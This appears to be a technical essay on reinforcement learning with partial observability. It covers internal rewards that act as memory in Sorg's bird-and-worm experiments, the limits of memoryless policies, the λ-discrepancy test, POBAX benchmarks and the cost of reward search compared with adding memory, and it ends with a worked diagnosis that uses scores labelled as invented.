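These are averages over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. With the objective reward, the bird ate 1.7 worms per run, about 700 times fewer than a bird acting at random. Sorg explains in his thesis that the bird tends to get stuck exploring the same location. Its model is probably the cause. If the bird has reached the end of a corridor ten times and found a worm there once, the model predicts a worm on 10% of future visits. Further failures lower this figure but never bring it to zero. The model also predicts that actions the bird has never tried will have no effect, so unexplored corridors look worthless. The bird keeps returning to the end of the same corridor, even though no worm can appear there until the bird has eaten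 somewhere else.

The belief-state result is the best possible without seeing the worm. After eating in an outer corridor, the bird should check the middle one, which takes five moves, and then, if the worm isn't there, the far one, which takes five more. After eating in the middle corridor, it needs five moves to check one outer corridor and six more to check the other. Including one step for eating, the bird averages 8⅔ steps per worm, or 0.1154 worms per step.

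### How the recency reward keeps a record

The best internal reward gave the bird 0.147 for having just eaten and put a weight of 0.989 on the recency feature from the planning-depth experiment. That feature is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action at the same observation.

At every step, the bird updates its counts, which changes the rewards for actions all over the grid. It then plans as if the new rewards were permanent, takes the first action and starts again. Repeating that action would now earn almost nothing, while the other actions have become slightly more attractive.

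Suppose the bird goes right from the middle cell of a corridor, finds nothing at the end and returns to the middle cell. It last went right there two steps ago, so the recency feature for going right is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If it last went left there 20 steps ago, the feature for going left is 0.95, so the reward favours leaving the corridor. When the bird next enters the corridor and reaches the middle cell, say 18 steps after it last went right there, the feature is 0.944 for right and 0.938 for left, so the reward slightly favours going in. The bird sees the same thing both times, but the reward favours opposite actions because the counts record where it has been.

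The bird's policy therefore uses memory. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, make this explicit by writing the reward as R(i, o, a), where i is an internal state that the agent updates after every step. The probability of each action depends on both i and the observation o. An agent that doesn't look ahead chooses between actions by comparing their rewards directly, so the counts are an input to its policy.

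### What a bird without memory could earn

Sorg and colleagues did not measure the best memoryless policy, so their results alone do not show how much of the improvement required memory. But the task is small enough to work this out.

A deterministic memoryless bird can eat at most two worms in its life, because it must always do the same thing in the middle cell of a given corridor. If it always goes right, it can never leave that corridor after reaching the end, and if it always goes left, it can never reach the end from outside. At best, it starts at one end, eats there, moves to another corridor and eats once more before getting stuck.

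Randomising its moves helps the bird. A bird that chooses with equal probability among the moves not blocked by a wall, and eats any worm it finds, needs 43⅔ steps per worm on average. That is 0.023 worms per step, nearly four times the rate of the fully random bird, which wastes many of its actions.

No memoryless policy can do much better than twice that. Let e be the probability that the bird enters a corridor when standing at its mouth, rather than moving along to another corridor. Let p be the probability that it continues to the end when it is in the middle cell. There are two conflicting requirements:

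- After eating, the bird has to get away from a corridor that is now empty. This takes 2/[(1 − p)(1 − e)] steps on average before it moves along.
- Once it reaches the mouth of the right corridor, it has to get to the worm. Each attempt takes at least two steps and succeeds with probability pe, so this takes at least 2/(pe) steps on average.

High values of p and e make worms easy to reach but empty corridors hard to leave. Reaching a worm and leaving the empty corridor together take at least 16 steps, with the minimum at p = e = 1/2. Eating takes one more step, and moving between corridors takes at least 4/3 steps on average. A memoryless bird therefore needs at least 18⅓ steps per worm, which limits it to 0.055 worms per step. The limit holds even if p and e differ between corridors, because the bird has to enter and leave each one equally often.

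With the recency reward, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, more than any memoryless policy could. The counts made this possible by giving the bird a larger policy class, so the result doesn't contradict the limit on what rewards can achieve. If the counts stopped updating, the bird would have a fixed reward for each action at each observation. Once its model settled, it would then follow a deterministic memoryless policy, apart from ties, and would soon stop eating.

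The bird could do even better with much less memory. Two bits can store one of four instructions: "top", "bottom", "middle, then top" or "middle, then bottom". After eating at the top, for example, the bird would store "middle, then bottom", and if it found the middle empty, it would change the instruction to "bottom". Two bits are enough for the bird to match the belief-state agent. The recency reward needs a count for each of five actions at each of 15 possible observations, and it also rewards the bird for walking into walls it has not walked into recently.

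### Separating the record from the reward

Sorg and colleagues did not try a natural control, which would be to keep the objective reward and show the bird its recency counts as part of its observation. If the bird did just as well, the history-dependent reward would have mattered only as a way to give it those counts.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because with 75 changing counts in its observation, the bird would rarely see the same thing twice, and a model based on counting repeated observations would learn almost nothing. The recency reward avoids this by reducing each count to one number that the planner can use directly, without predicting how the counts will change. Giving the bird the two-bit instructions would be a fairer control.

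Sorg's thesis compares two types of reward more closely, adjusting each by following a gradient. One type had a separate adjustable number for each action at each observation, so it ignored history but could express any memoryless policy. The other type used recency and had only four adjustable weights. Sorg tested both types with the worm visible and with it hidden, in a version of the grid where moves failed 10% of the time.

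When the bird could see the worm, the history-free rewards led to nearly optimal performance at every planning depth, while the recency rewards fell short at shallow depths. When the worm was hidden, the history-free rewards did poorly and the recency rewards did better. This is the pattern to expect if the recency rewards help by recording history. However, the gradient method can stop at a local optimum, so the poor result for history-free rewards does not by itself show that no history-free reward could do better.

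With the worm hidden, the recency reward helped only slightly when the bird planned one step ahead, and much more when it planned further. The bird had the same counts in both cases, so it needed both that record and a planner that could turn it into a route. This supports the view that reward and memory work together.

### Keeping away from the dark room

A reward can also help by steering an agent away from places where its observations are ambiguous. Sorg and colleagues tested this in a grid with a dark room in the centre. The room covers two cells that the agent, a bird, cannot tell apart. The bird sees its location everywhere else, and it always sees the worm, which appears in one of two corners. Moves fail 10% of the time.

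With the objective reward, the bird kept entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The new reward penalised the bird for going where its model was unreliable. For each possible result of an action, the bird keeps a running average of its prediction errors:

μ ← μ + 0.1(δ − μ)

If the result occurs, δ is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it. Otherwise, δ is the negative of that probability. The penalty is proportional to the squares of these averages.

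This distinguishes a bad model from ordinary chance. If a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts this correctly, the error is 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 the other time, so it averages zero. Suppose instead that the model gives the bird an even chance of leaving the dark room on either side, but the bird comes out on the same side ten times in a row. Each error is 0.5, and a running average that started at zero reaches about 0.33.

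Since the bird starts with a poor model of everything, this penalty alone could discourage it from exploring. The reward therefore includes a small bonus for actions the bird has rarely tried, and this bonus shrinks with experience.

Sorg and colleagues also tested the same agent in a windy room. Here the bird can see everything, but its model wrongly assumes that its next location doesn't depend on where the worm is. A fan in one cell blows the bird away from the worm 95% of the time. With the objective reward, the bird tries to push through the wind, although walking around it is faster. The table gives worms eaten per step in both rooms, including for rewards tuned in the other room.

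| Reward | Dark room | Windy room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (random actions) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Tuned for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Tuned for the windy room | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the problem cells | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The rounded reward used weights of 0.25 for eating, −1 for model error and 0.05 for novelty. It worked almost as well as the tuned rewards in both rooms, which suggests that the exact weights matter little. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary test. The two rooms also share an important feature, a safe route around the trouble.

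The error averages also depend on history, but they help in a different way from the recency counts. Outside the dark room, the bird sees everything it needs, so a memoryless policy can steer it around the room. The bird could already have followed that policy under the objective reward, and the new reward helped the bird find it. The improvement from 0.0138 to 0.0895 therefore came almost entirely from closing a learning gap. A fixed penalty for entering the dark room would probably have worked too, if the designer had known where to put it.

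The 0.0903 in the table is not the limit for an agent with memory. Sorg expects a belief-state agent to go through the dark room, but did not build one. Avoiding the room also means that the bird might never find out if someone turned on the lights, because the error averages change only when it enters.

Whitehead and Ballard had an earlier method for limiting the harm from ambiguous observations. Their agent chose where to look, so it could get either a clear or an ambiguous reading of the same situation. It learned where to look while learning the task, using a modified learning rule that suppressed the effects of ambiguous readings. The method was limited to deterministic tasks with rewards only at goals. In a deterministic world, if the same action after the same reading has different results, the reading must cover more than one state. When moves can go wrong by chance, different results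 no longer prove this, which is why the running average in the dark room is useful.

An agent can't always avoid ambiguous places. The bird that can't see the worm has to pass through the middle cells of the corridors to eat, and in the two-state task both states look alike. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (Jodogne and Piater, 2007) describes an agent that removes the ambiguity instead. The agent starts by treating all camera images as the same. It analyses the rewards it has received to find groups of images that need different actions, then picks a visual feature that separates them. This works only if the images differ, so the agent could not separate the two cells of the dark room, where the sensor gives the same reading.

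### Notes, trails and rewards as inputs

The bird's recency counts are one of several ways to keep a record outside the policy. Peshkin and colleagues gave their agent bits it could read and write, and considered two designs. In the first, each bit comes with an extra action that changes it, so every change takes a step. In the second, each action also sets all the bits, which takes no extra time but multiplies the number of actions by 2ᴸ for L bits. With two bits, the bird's five actions would become seven in the first design and 20 in the second. In both designs the agent has to learn what to write, whereas the recency counts update automatically.

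An agent can also leave traces in its environment. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent saw a particular other thing earlier. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded must have seen it unfolded before. They prove that at least one earlier observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about what comes next.

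They tested this with Q-learners that looked for a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell had its own faint pattern of pixels, and the agents had no memory apart from what they learned. In one version, the shortest path to the goal was drawn on the floor. In another, the agent left a trail that gradually faded. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs for agents with different numbers of weights per action.

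| Weights per action | No path | Own fading trail | Shortest path shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 184 | 250 | 6,467 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 2,029 | 6,969 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 7,599 | 9,697 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 7,639 | 9,272 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 8,085 | 9,514 |

The drawn path produced by far the largest gains, but it is a doubtful example of memory. The agent did not make the path, and the path contains information about the goal that the agent never gathered, so it works more like a signpost.

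The fading trail is a true record of where the agent has been, like the bird's recency counts made visible on the floor. It is the nearest thing here to the missing control, because the agent saw the record while the way it was rewarded stayed the same. The trail increased total reward by a modest 11% for an agent with 256 weights. Martin and colleagues found that this agent with a trail also did significantly better than one with 400 weights and no trail, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit because, without a trail, the agent with 400 weights did worse than the one with 256.

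Aliasing was probably worst for the agents with 16 weights, which saw only 16 pixels. Since about a tenth of the pixels are black, roughly 30 of the 169 cells would look blank to them. Even with the trail, these agents did far worse than those that saw the shortest path. A record of the past may be of little use to an agent that hasn't yet found a good route.

The reward can also be an input to the policy. Whitehead and Ballard's 1991 formal model allows this, because the agent's decisions can depend on the whole sequence of its past readings and rewards. The benefit depends on what information the reward provides. In the two-state task, reading the last reward raised a memoryless agent's average from 0 to 1/3. The bird would gain nothing from reading the objective reward, because it shows only that the bird has just eaten, which the bird can already see.

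The bird can calculate the recency reward from its own experience, unlike a reward that depends on hidden states. The recency reward therefore counts as memory, and the bird can use it wherever it goes.

### Does it matter what the designer calls it?

A designer could still argue for changing the reward. Adding one reward term increased the bird's catch from 1.7 worms per run to about 14,900, with the same sensors and planner. The belief-state agent did better, but it had to learn a model with hidden states and plan over its beliefs, which generally takes much more computation. The recency term is not specific to worms or corridors, so it may be useful in other tasks where an agent has to keep searching. Sorg traces the idea to Richard Sutton's 1990 work, which used a similar bonus to make an agent recheck parts of a changing environment.

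This is a good argument for using the recency reward, but the explanation still affects what the designer should expect. A designer who concluded that rewards can make up for aliasing in general might next tune a history-free reward for a memoryless bird. That bird could not exceed 0.055 worms per step, however the reward was tuned. The designer also needs to know that the recency counts must keep running after training.

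Sorg and colleagues found their reward by simulating the bird with many different weights, and what Bratman and colleagues call "weak mitigation" doesn't count that effort. A designer with the same simulator could have put the same effort into looking for a good two-bit memory instead. The best one would catch 55% more worms than the bird did with the best reward.

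## How to tell whether to change the reward or the representation

When an agent performs poorly, its designer can spend computing time on a new reward, on memory or on the learning method. A new reward can at most close the learning gap, while memory or better sensors can reduce the representation gap. Estimating both gaps first therefore helps the designer choose a remedy.

### Training agents that see different amounts

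The usual test is to train three agents on the same task with the same reward. One acts on the current observation alone, one also has memory, and one sees the full state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* uses this comparison to select tasks for the POBAX benchmark. A task is memory-improvable if an agent with more information about the state does better than one with less, when the agents are otherwise as similar as possible.

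Adding a fourth agent makes the comparison more useful. In POBAX's version of Battleship, the agent fires at a ten-by-ten grid and observes only whether its last shot hit. An agent with perfect memory would see a chart of all its hits and misses, and one with the full state would also see the ships. The ships cover 14 cells, so the full-state agent can always finish in 14 shots, but the perfect-memory agent can't guarantee that. The difference in performance between these two agents is the part of the representation gap that only better sensors can close. In the two-state task with an even start, that difference is 1 point out of 10.

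POBAX includes mazes, simulated robots and a survival game. Its designers trained three methods with memory, two using recurrent networks and one a transformer, with 30 runs per task. All three did better than the memoryless agent and worse than the agent with more information.

### Why trained scores can mislead

A trained agent's score is only a lower bound on what its policy class allows. If F is the full-state agent's score and O is the memoryless agent's, then

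F − O = representation gap + learning gap of the memoryless agent − learning gap of the full-state agent

The comparison exaggerates the representation gap if the memoryless agent learns badly, and understates it if the full-state agent does.

Both errors occur in practice. On simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* reports that recurrent agents often did better than memoryless agents that saw everything. More information cannot lower the best possible score, so the full-state agents must have had large learning gaps. Network width and the number of simulations running in parallel also changed the results considerably. An earlier benchmark suggested that memory does not help in Battleship, but the newer paper attributes that result to a lack of tuning.

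*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error in a task where both gaps are known exactly. The agent must keep a quantity near zero while a hidden influence disturbs it. The ideal controller has a cost of 0.1989 and the best memoryless policy has a cost of 0.2196, a representation gap of about 10%. But a standard learner using one-step value estimates settles at a cost of 0.2964, 35% above the best memoryless policy. Its estimates wrongly include the persistent effect of the hidden influence as part of the values themselves, so it corrects far too strongly.

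Gözel also trained agents with PPO, the method used in the lava experiments. At λ = 0.9, the median memoryless agent had a cost of 0.3175. This was 0.1186 higher than the ideal controller's cost, and the representation gap accounted for only 0.0207, or 17%, of the difference. Raising λ to 0.99 lowered the agent's cost to 0.2338. An agent that made good use of its last 32 observations could have done better than any memoryless policy, but giving the agent this history made almost no difference at either setting. A designer might easily have concluded from this result that memory was useless for the task.

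A result from one task is weak evidence for raising λ on every task. In POBAX's tuning of memoryless agents, the best λ was 0.3 or lower on five of eleven tasks and 0.95 on four. Still, changing λ is easy, so it makes sense to try it before redesigning the reward or the agent.

Bounds are more reliable than a single comparison. The return of any policy in the class is a lower bound on the best return, whether the policy comes from the luckiest training run, a hand-written rule or imitation. An upper bound requires an argument or a calculation. In POBAX's T-shaped maze, for example, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end, where the correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one loses 0.1. A memoryless agent cannot average more than (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95 at the junction, before discounting, while an agent that remembers can earn 4 every time.

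### Two estimates of the same value

The designer may not have access to the full state, even in training. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for hidden state that uses only what the agent observes. The test estimates one policy's value function twice, using TD(λ) with a different λ each time, and measures the difference between the estimates, called the λ-discrepancy.

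The earlier example with a red room and a blue room shows how the estimates separate. Both rooms lead to halls that look the same, and leaving the hall earns 2 after the red room and 0 after the blue one. If the agent visits the rooms equally often, the estimates are:

| Observation | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red room | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue room | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall | 1 | 1 | 0 |

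As before, the estimates at λ = 0 use the hall's blended value, while those at λ = 1 are exact. Each episode visits one room and one hall, so the root-mean-square difference is √(1/2), or about 0.71. If the agent had one bit of memory to record the room, the hall would be worth 2 or 0 depending on that bit. Both estimates would be correct, so the discrepancy would be zero.

In a fully observed task, the discrepancy is always zero. The value of a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so the estimator can stop following an episode at any state and substitute that state's true value without changing the average. TD(λ) mixes estimates that make this substitution after different numbers of steps, so the true values are its solution for every λ. Under aliasing, the substitution can change the average because the expected return after an observation may depend on what came before it.

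Allen and colleagues prove that if the discrepancy is non-zero for any policy, it is non-zero for almost every policy, but the exceptions can matter. In the two-state task, the coin-flip policy has an expected return of 0 from both hidden states, so every estimate is 0 and so is the discrepancy. If the agent chooses A with probability 0.6, then at γ = 0.9 the long-run estimates for B are −0.16 at λ = 0 and 0.056 at λ = 1. Because the coin-flip is the best memoryless policy, a designer who tested only a well-trained agent could miss the problem. Testing slightly altered policies as well would reveal it.

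In a few tasks the discrepancy is zero for every policy even though the agent needs memory. In one, the agent sees two colours in turn, then must go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. Neither colour alone helps, so every observation has an expected return of zero at every λ. Allen and colleagues found that adding one bit of memory with random update rules almost always made the discrepancy nonzero.

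A positive λ-discrepancy shows that hidden state is distorting value estimates, but it does not measure either gap. The designer still has to find out how much the distortion lowers the return. The two-room task has a discrepancy of 0.71 but no representation gap, and raising λ or choosing a suitable hidden-state potential would be enough there. The coin-flip policy has a representation gap of 10 even though its discrepancy is zero.

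### Training memory to remove the discrepancy

Researchers can also use the discrepancy to decide what an agent should remember. Allen and colleagues first tried this on small problems where they could calculate the discrepancy exactly. They used gradient descent to adjust the rules for updating a small memory so as to minimize the discrepancy, then trained a policy that could read the memory. The resulting policies earned more reward than memoryless ones.

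For larger problems, they gave a recurrent PPO agent two value networks with different values of λ and added the squared difference between their outputs to the training loss. They kept the ordinary value losses because two networks with identical outputs could otherwise minimize the new term without learning anything. They tested this on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, with 30 runs for each method. The extra loss significantly improved results over ordinary recurrent training on all four.

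On the larger RockSample task, agents trained without the discrepancy loss quickly learned to leave immediately for 10 points and never improved. They already had a recurrent network, so much of their shortfall was probably a learning gap. Adding the loss improved performance without any change to the reward. Having two value networks does not by itself explain the improvement, because versions with both networks but no discrepancy loss never performed best in tuning.

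POBAX has since used the method as one of its three baselines for learning memory. It takes more tuning than the others, with 54 combinations of settings to try on the T-shaped maze, compared with 24 for an ordinary recurrent agent.

Another test is whether history improves predictions. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, then measures how much two earlier steps reduce the remaining error. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the score was 0 with full observations. When the velocities were hidden, it was 0.42 for a trained agent but only 0.002 for an agent acting at random, so the choice of policy matters here too.

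Mysore's score is less reliable on other tasks. When Mysore added increasingly persistent noise to the observations, the score moved in the wrong direction in 8 of 16 combinations of task and algorithm, because the first prediction step picked up the pattern that the second was meant to find. Even when the score is correct, the agent might not need more memory, since history can help predict details that are irrelevant to reward.

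### What a new reward costs

Testing a potential based on a map may take only a few training runs. Searching over unrestricted rewards takes far more, since each candidate usually needs at least one run.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) measured how much training this takes on small grid tasks with keys and doors. The candidate rewards depended on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. Twelve numbers set how much each event was worth and how that changed over time. Evaluating 240 candidates and retesting the best six took 1,560 training runs of 2 million steps each, or about 3.1 billion steps.

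Much of the apparent benefit of using evolutionary search instead of simpler random search was luck. The evolutionary search found a reward with an average success rate over training of 0.707, compared with 0.610 for the best reward from random search. On fresh runs, the evolutionary reward's rate fell to 0.587, while the random-search reward's rose to 0.632. All three finalists from the evolutionary search did worse when retested, and all three from random search did better.

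The winning evolved reward helped on a task that the search had not used. Agents learned better with it than with the task's own reward or a novelty bonus, but they solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. With a reward hand-designed around the task's key and locked door, they solved it in all 20. The evolved reward was also easy to exploit. When Metoyer added an action that triggered it without any progress on the task, average success on one of the original tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

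Language models can greatly reduce the amount of training the search requires. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward code, trains policies on it and revises it based on the results. The searches used to develop a new method took only 24 to 40 policy trainings each. However, only four of the 30 design choices tested across several methods and tasks clearly helped, and later revisions mostly adjusted the weights on existing reward terms. A designer still cannot assume that an approach that worked for one agent and task will work for another.

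### Rewards that suit only one learner

An internal reward may also stop working when the learner changes. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small grid world where the agent has to quench its thirst before it can eat. The agent saw its position and whether it was hungry or thirsty, and the objective was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

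In one study, researchers trained Q-learners on 5,196 rewards, with ten runs for each, and ranked the rewards by objective return. They repeated this with other settings and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had a τ between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth had a τ of 0.25. One reward led to an average score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

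Ten runs per reward leave some noise in the rankings, which would push τ towards zero. But repeat tests of up to 1,000 runs each confirmed that the same reward could produce very different results with different learners.

People overfit rewards in this way too. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning to design a reward and choose a learning algorithm for the same world. They checked 22 participants who had tried several rewards and settled on one that was valid in at least the easier layouts. For 15 of them, an earlier reward did much better than the final one under at least one standard algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 under a standard algorithm for one that scored 1,031 under the same algorithm.

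A designer who expects to add memory later should probably do so before tuning the reward, since a reward tuned for an agent without memory may not work once memory is added. Booth and colleagues studied only one small world, though, and Metoyer cites another study by Zheng and colleagues, from 2020, in which intrinsic rewards learned over many lifetimes did transfer to other kinds of agent.

### What memory costs

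A very short memory can be enough. In Mysore's CartPole test with hidden velocities, a memoryless PPO agent scored 43. Adding the two previous observations to its input raised the score to the maximum of 500 with the same 100,000 steps of training. The positions at successive steps reveal the velocity, so the agent had little to learn about what to remember.

Harder memory tasks take much more training. POBAX runs lasted 1 million steps on the T-shaped maze, 100 million on one of the larger mazes and 500 million on the survival game. The designers left out a third maze because it was too difficult for all three memory methods. A single run of the survival game uses about a sixth as many steps as Metoyer's entire reward search. The memoryless agent trained for just as long as the agents with memory, so what memory additionally requires is more computation per step and more settings to tune.

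The table compares the amount of training in these examples. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so it does not rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Training runs | Steps per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search over 240 rewards and retest the best (Metoyer) | 1,560 | 2 million |
| Have a language model write and revise rewards (*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*) | 24 to 40 per search | 1 million in one example |
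| Tune a recurrent agent on the T-shaped maze (*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*) | 120 | 1 million |
| Add two past observations on CartPole (Mysore) | 5 | 100,000 |

The form of memory also affects how efficiently an agent learns. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) analyses a running average of past observations, in which older observations gradually lose weight. When they lose weight slowly, learning from this average can be much more efficient than learning from a window of recent observations.

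Memory and sensors have to keep working after training, but an internal reward that only guides learning does not. Changing the reward therefore has an advantage if the finished agent must run on very simple hardware. Sometimes the designer cannot change the representation, because the sensors are already built in or the controller cannot store anything. A better reward may then be worth a lot of computation to find, but only if the learning gap is large. If the representation gap is the problem, the designer could change the environment instead, for example by putting up a sign where the agent has to choose.

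### A worked diagnosis with invented scores

Suppose two delivery robots act only on their current camera view. Robot A has to find a doorway in a long wall. Near the entrance, Robot B passes a sign that shows which way to turn at a later junction. The junction always looks the same, and left and right are equally likely to be correct. The scores below are invented and give the percentage of deliveries completed.

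| Invented score | Robot A | Robot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memoryless agent, average of ten runs | 55 | 48 |
| Memoryless agent, best run, retested on new deliveries | 88 | 49 |
| Agent with memory, average of ten runs | 60 | 93 |
| Agent that sees the full state | 96 | 97 |
| Upper bound for any memoryless policy | 100 | 50 |

The average memoryless agent falls short of the full-state agent by 41 points in one case and 49 in the other. These shortfalls are similar, but the other rows distinguish the two cases.

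Robot A's best run shows that a memoryless policy can complete 88% of deliveries, so the average run has a learning gap of at least 33 points, and the representation gap is at most 12. Memory barely helped, perhaps because the agents with memory also failed to find the doorway. If most failed runs end with the robot still searching along the wall, even after the designer has tried a higher λ, shaping is a sensible remedy. The designer could use minus the shortest-path distance to the destination as the potential, set it to zero wherever an episode ends, and judge the new agents by completed deliveries alone. The designer could instead use the policy from the best run, but if the robot needs retraining for every building, it is worth making good runs the norm.

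For Robot B, the task sets the upper bound. The robot sees the same view at the junction every time, so its policy can be right at most half the time. The learning gap is therefore at most 2 points, and the representation gap is at least 47. No reward could add more than 2 points, as long as the finished robot does not receive the reward as an input or keep learning. A bonus for looking at the sign would not help because the robot would forget what it saw. One bit of memory or a second sign at the junction would solve the problem.
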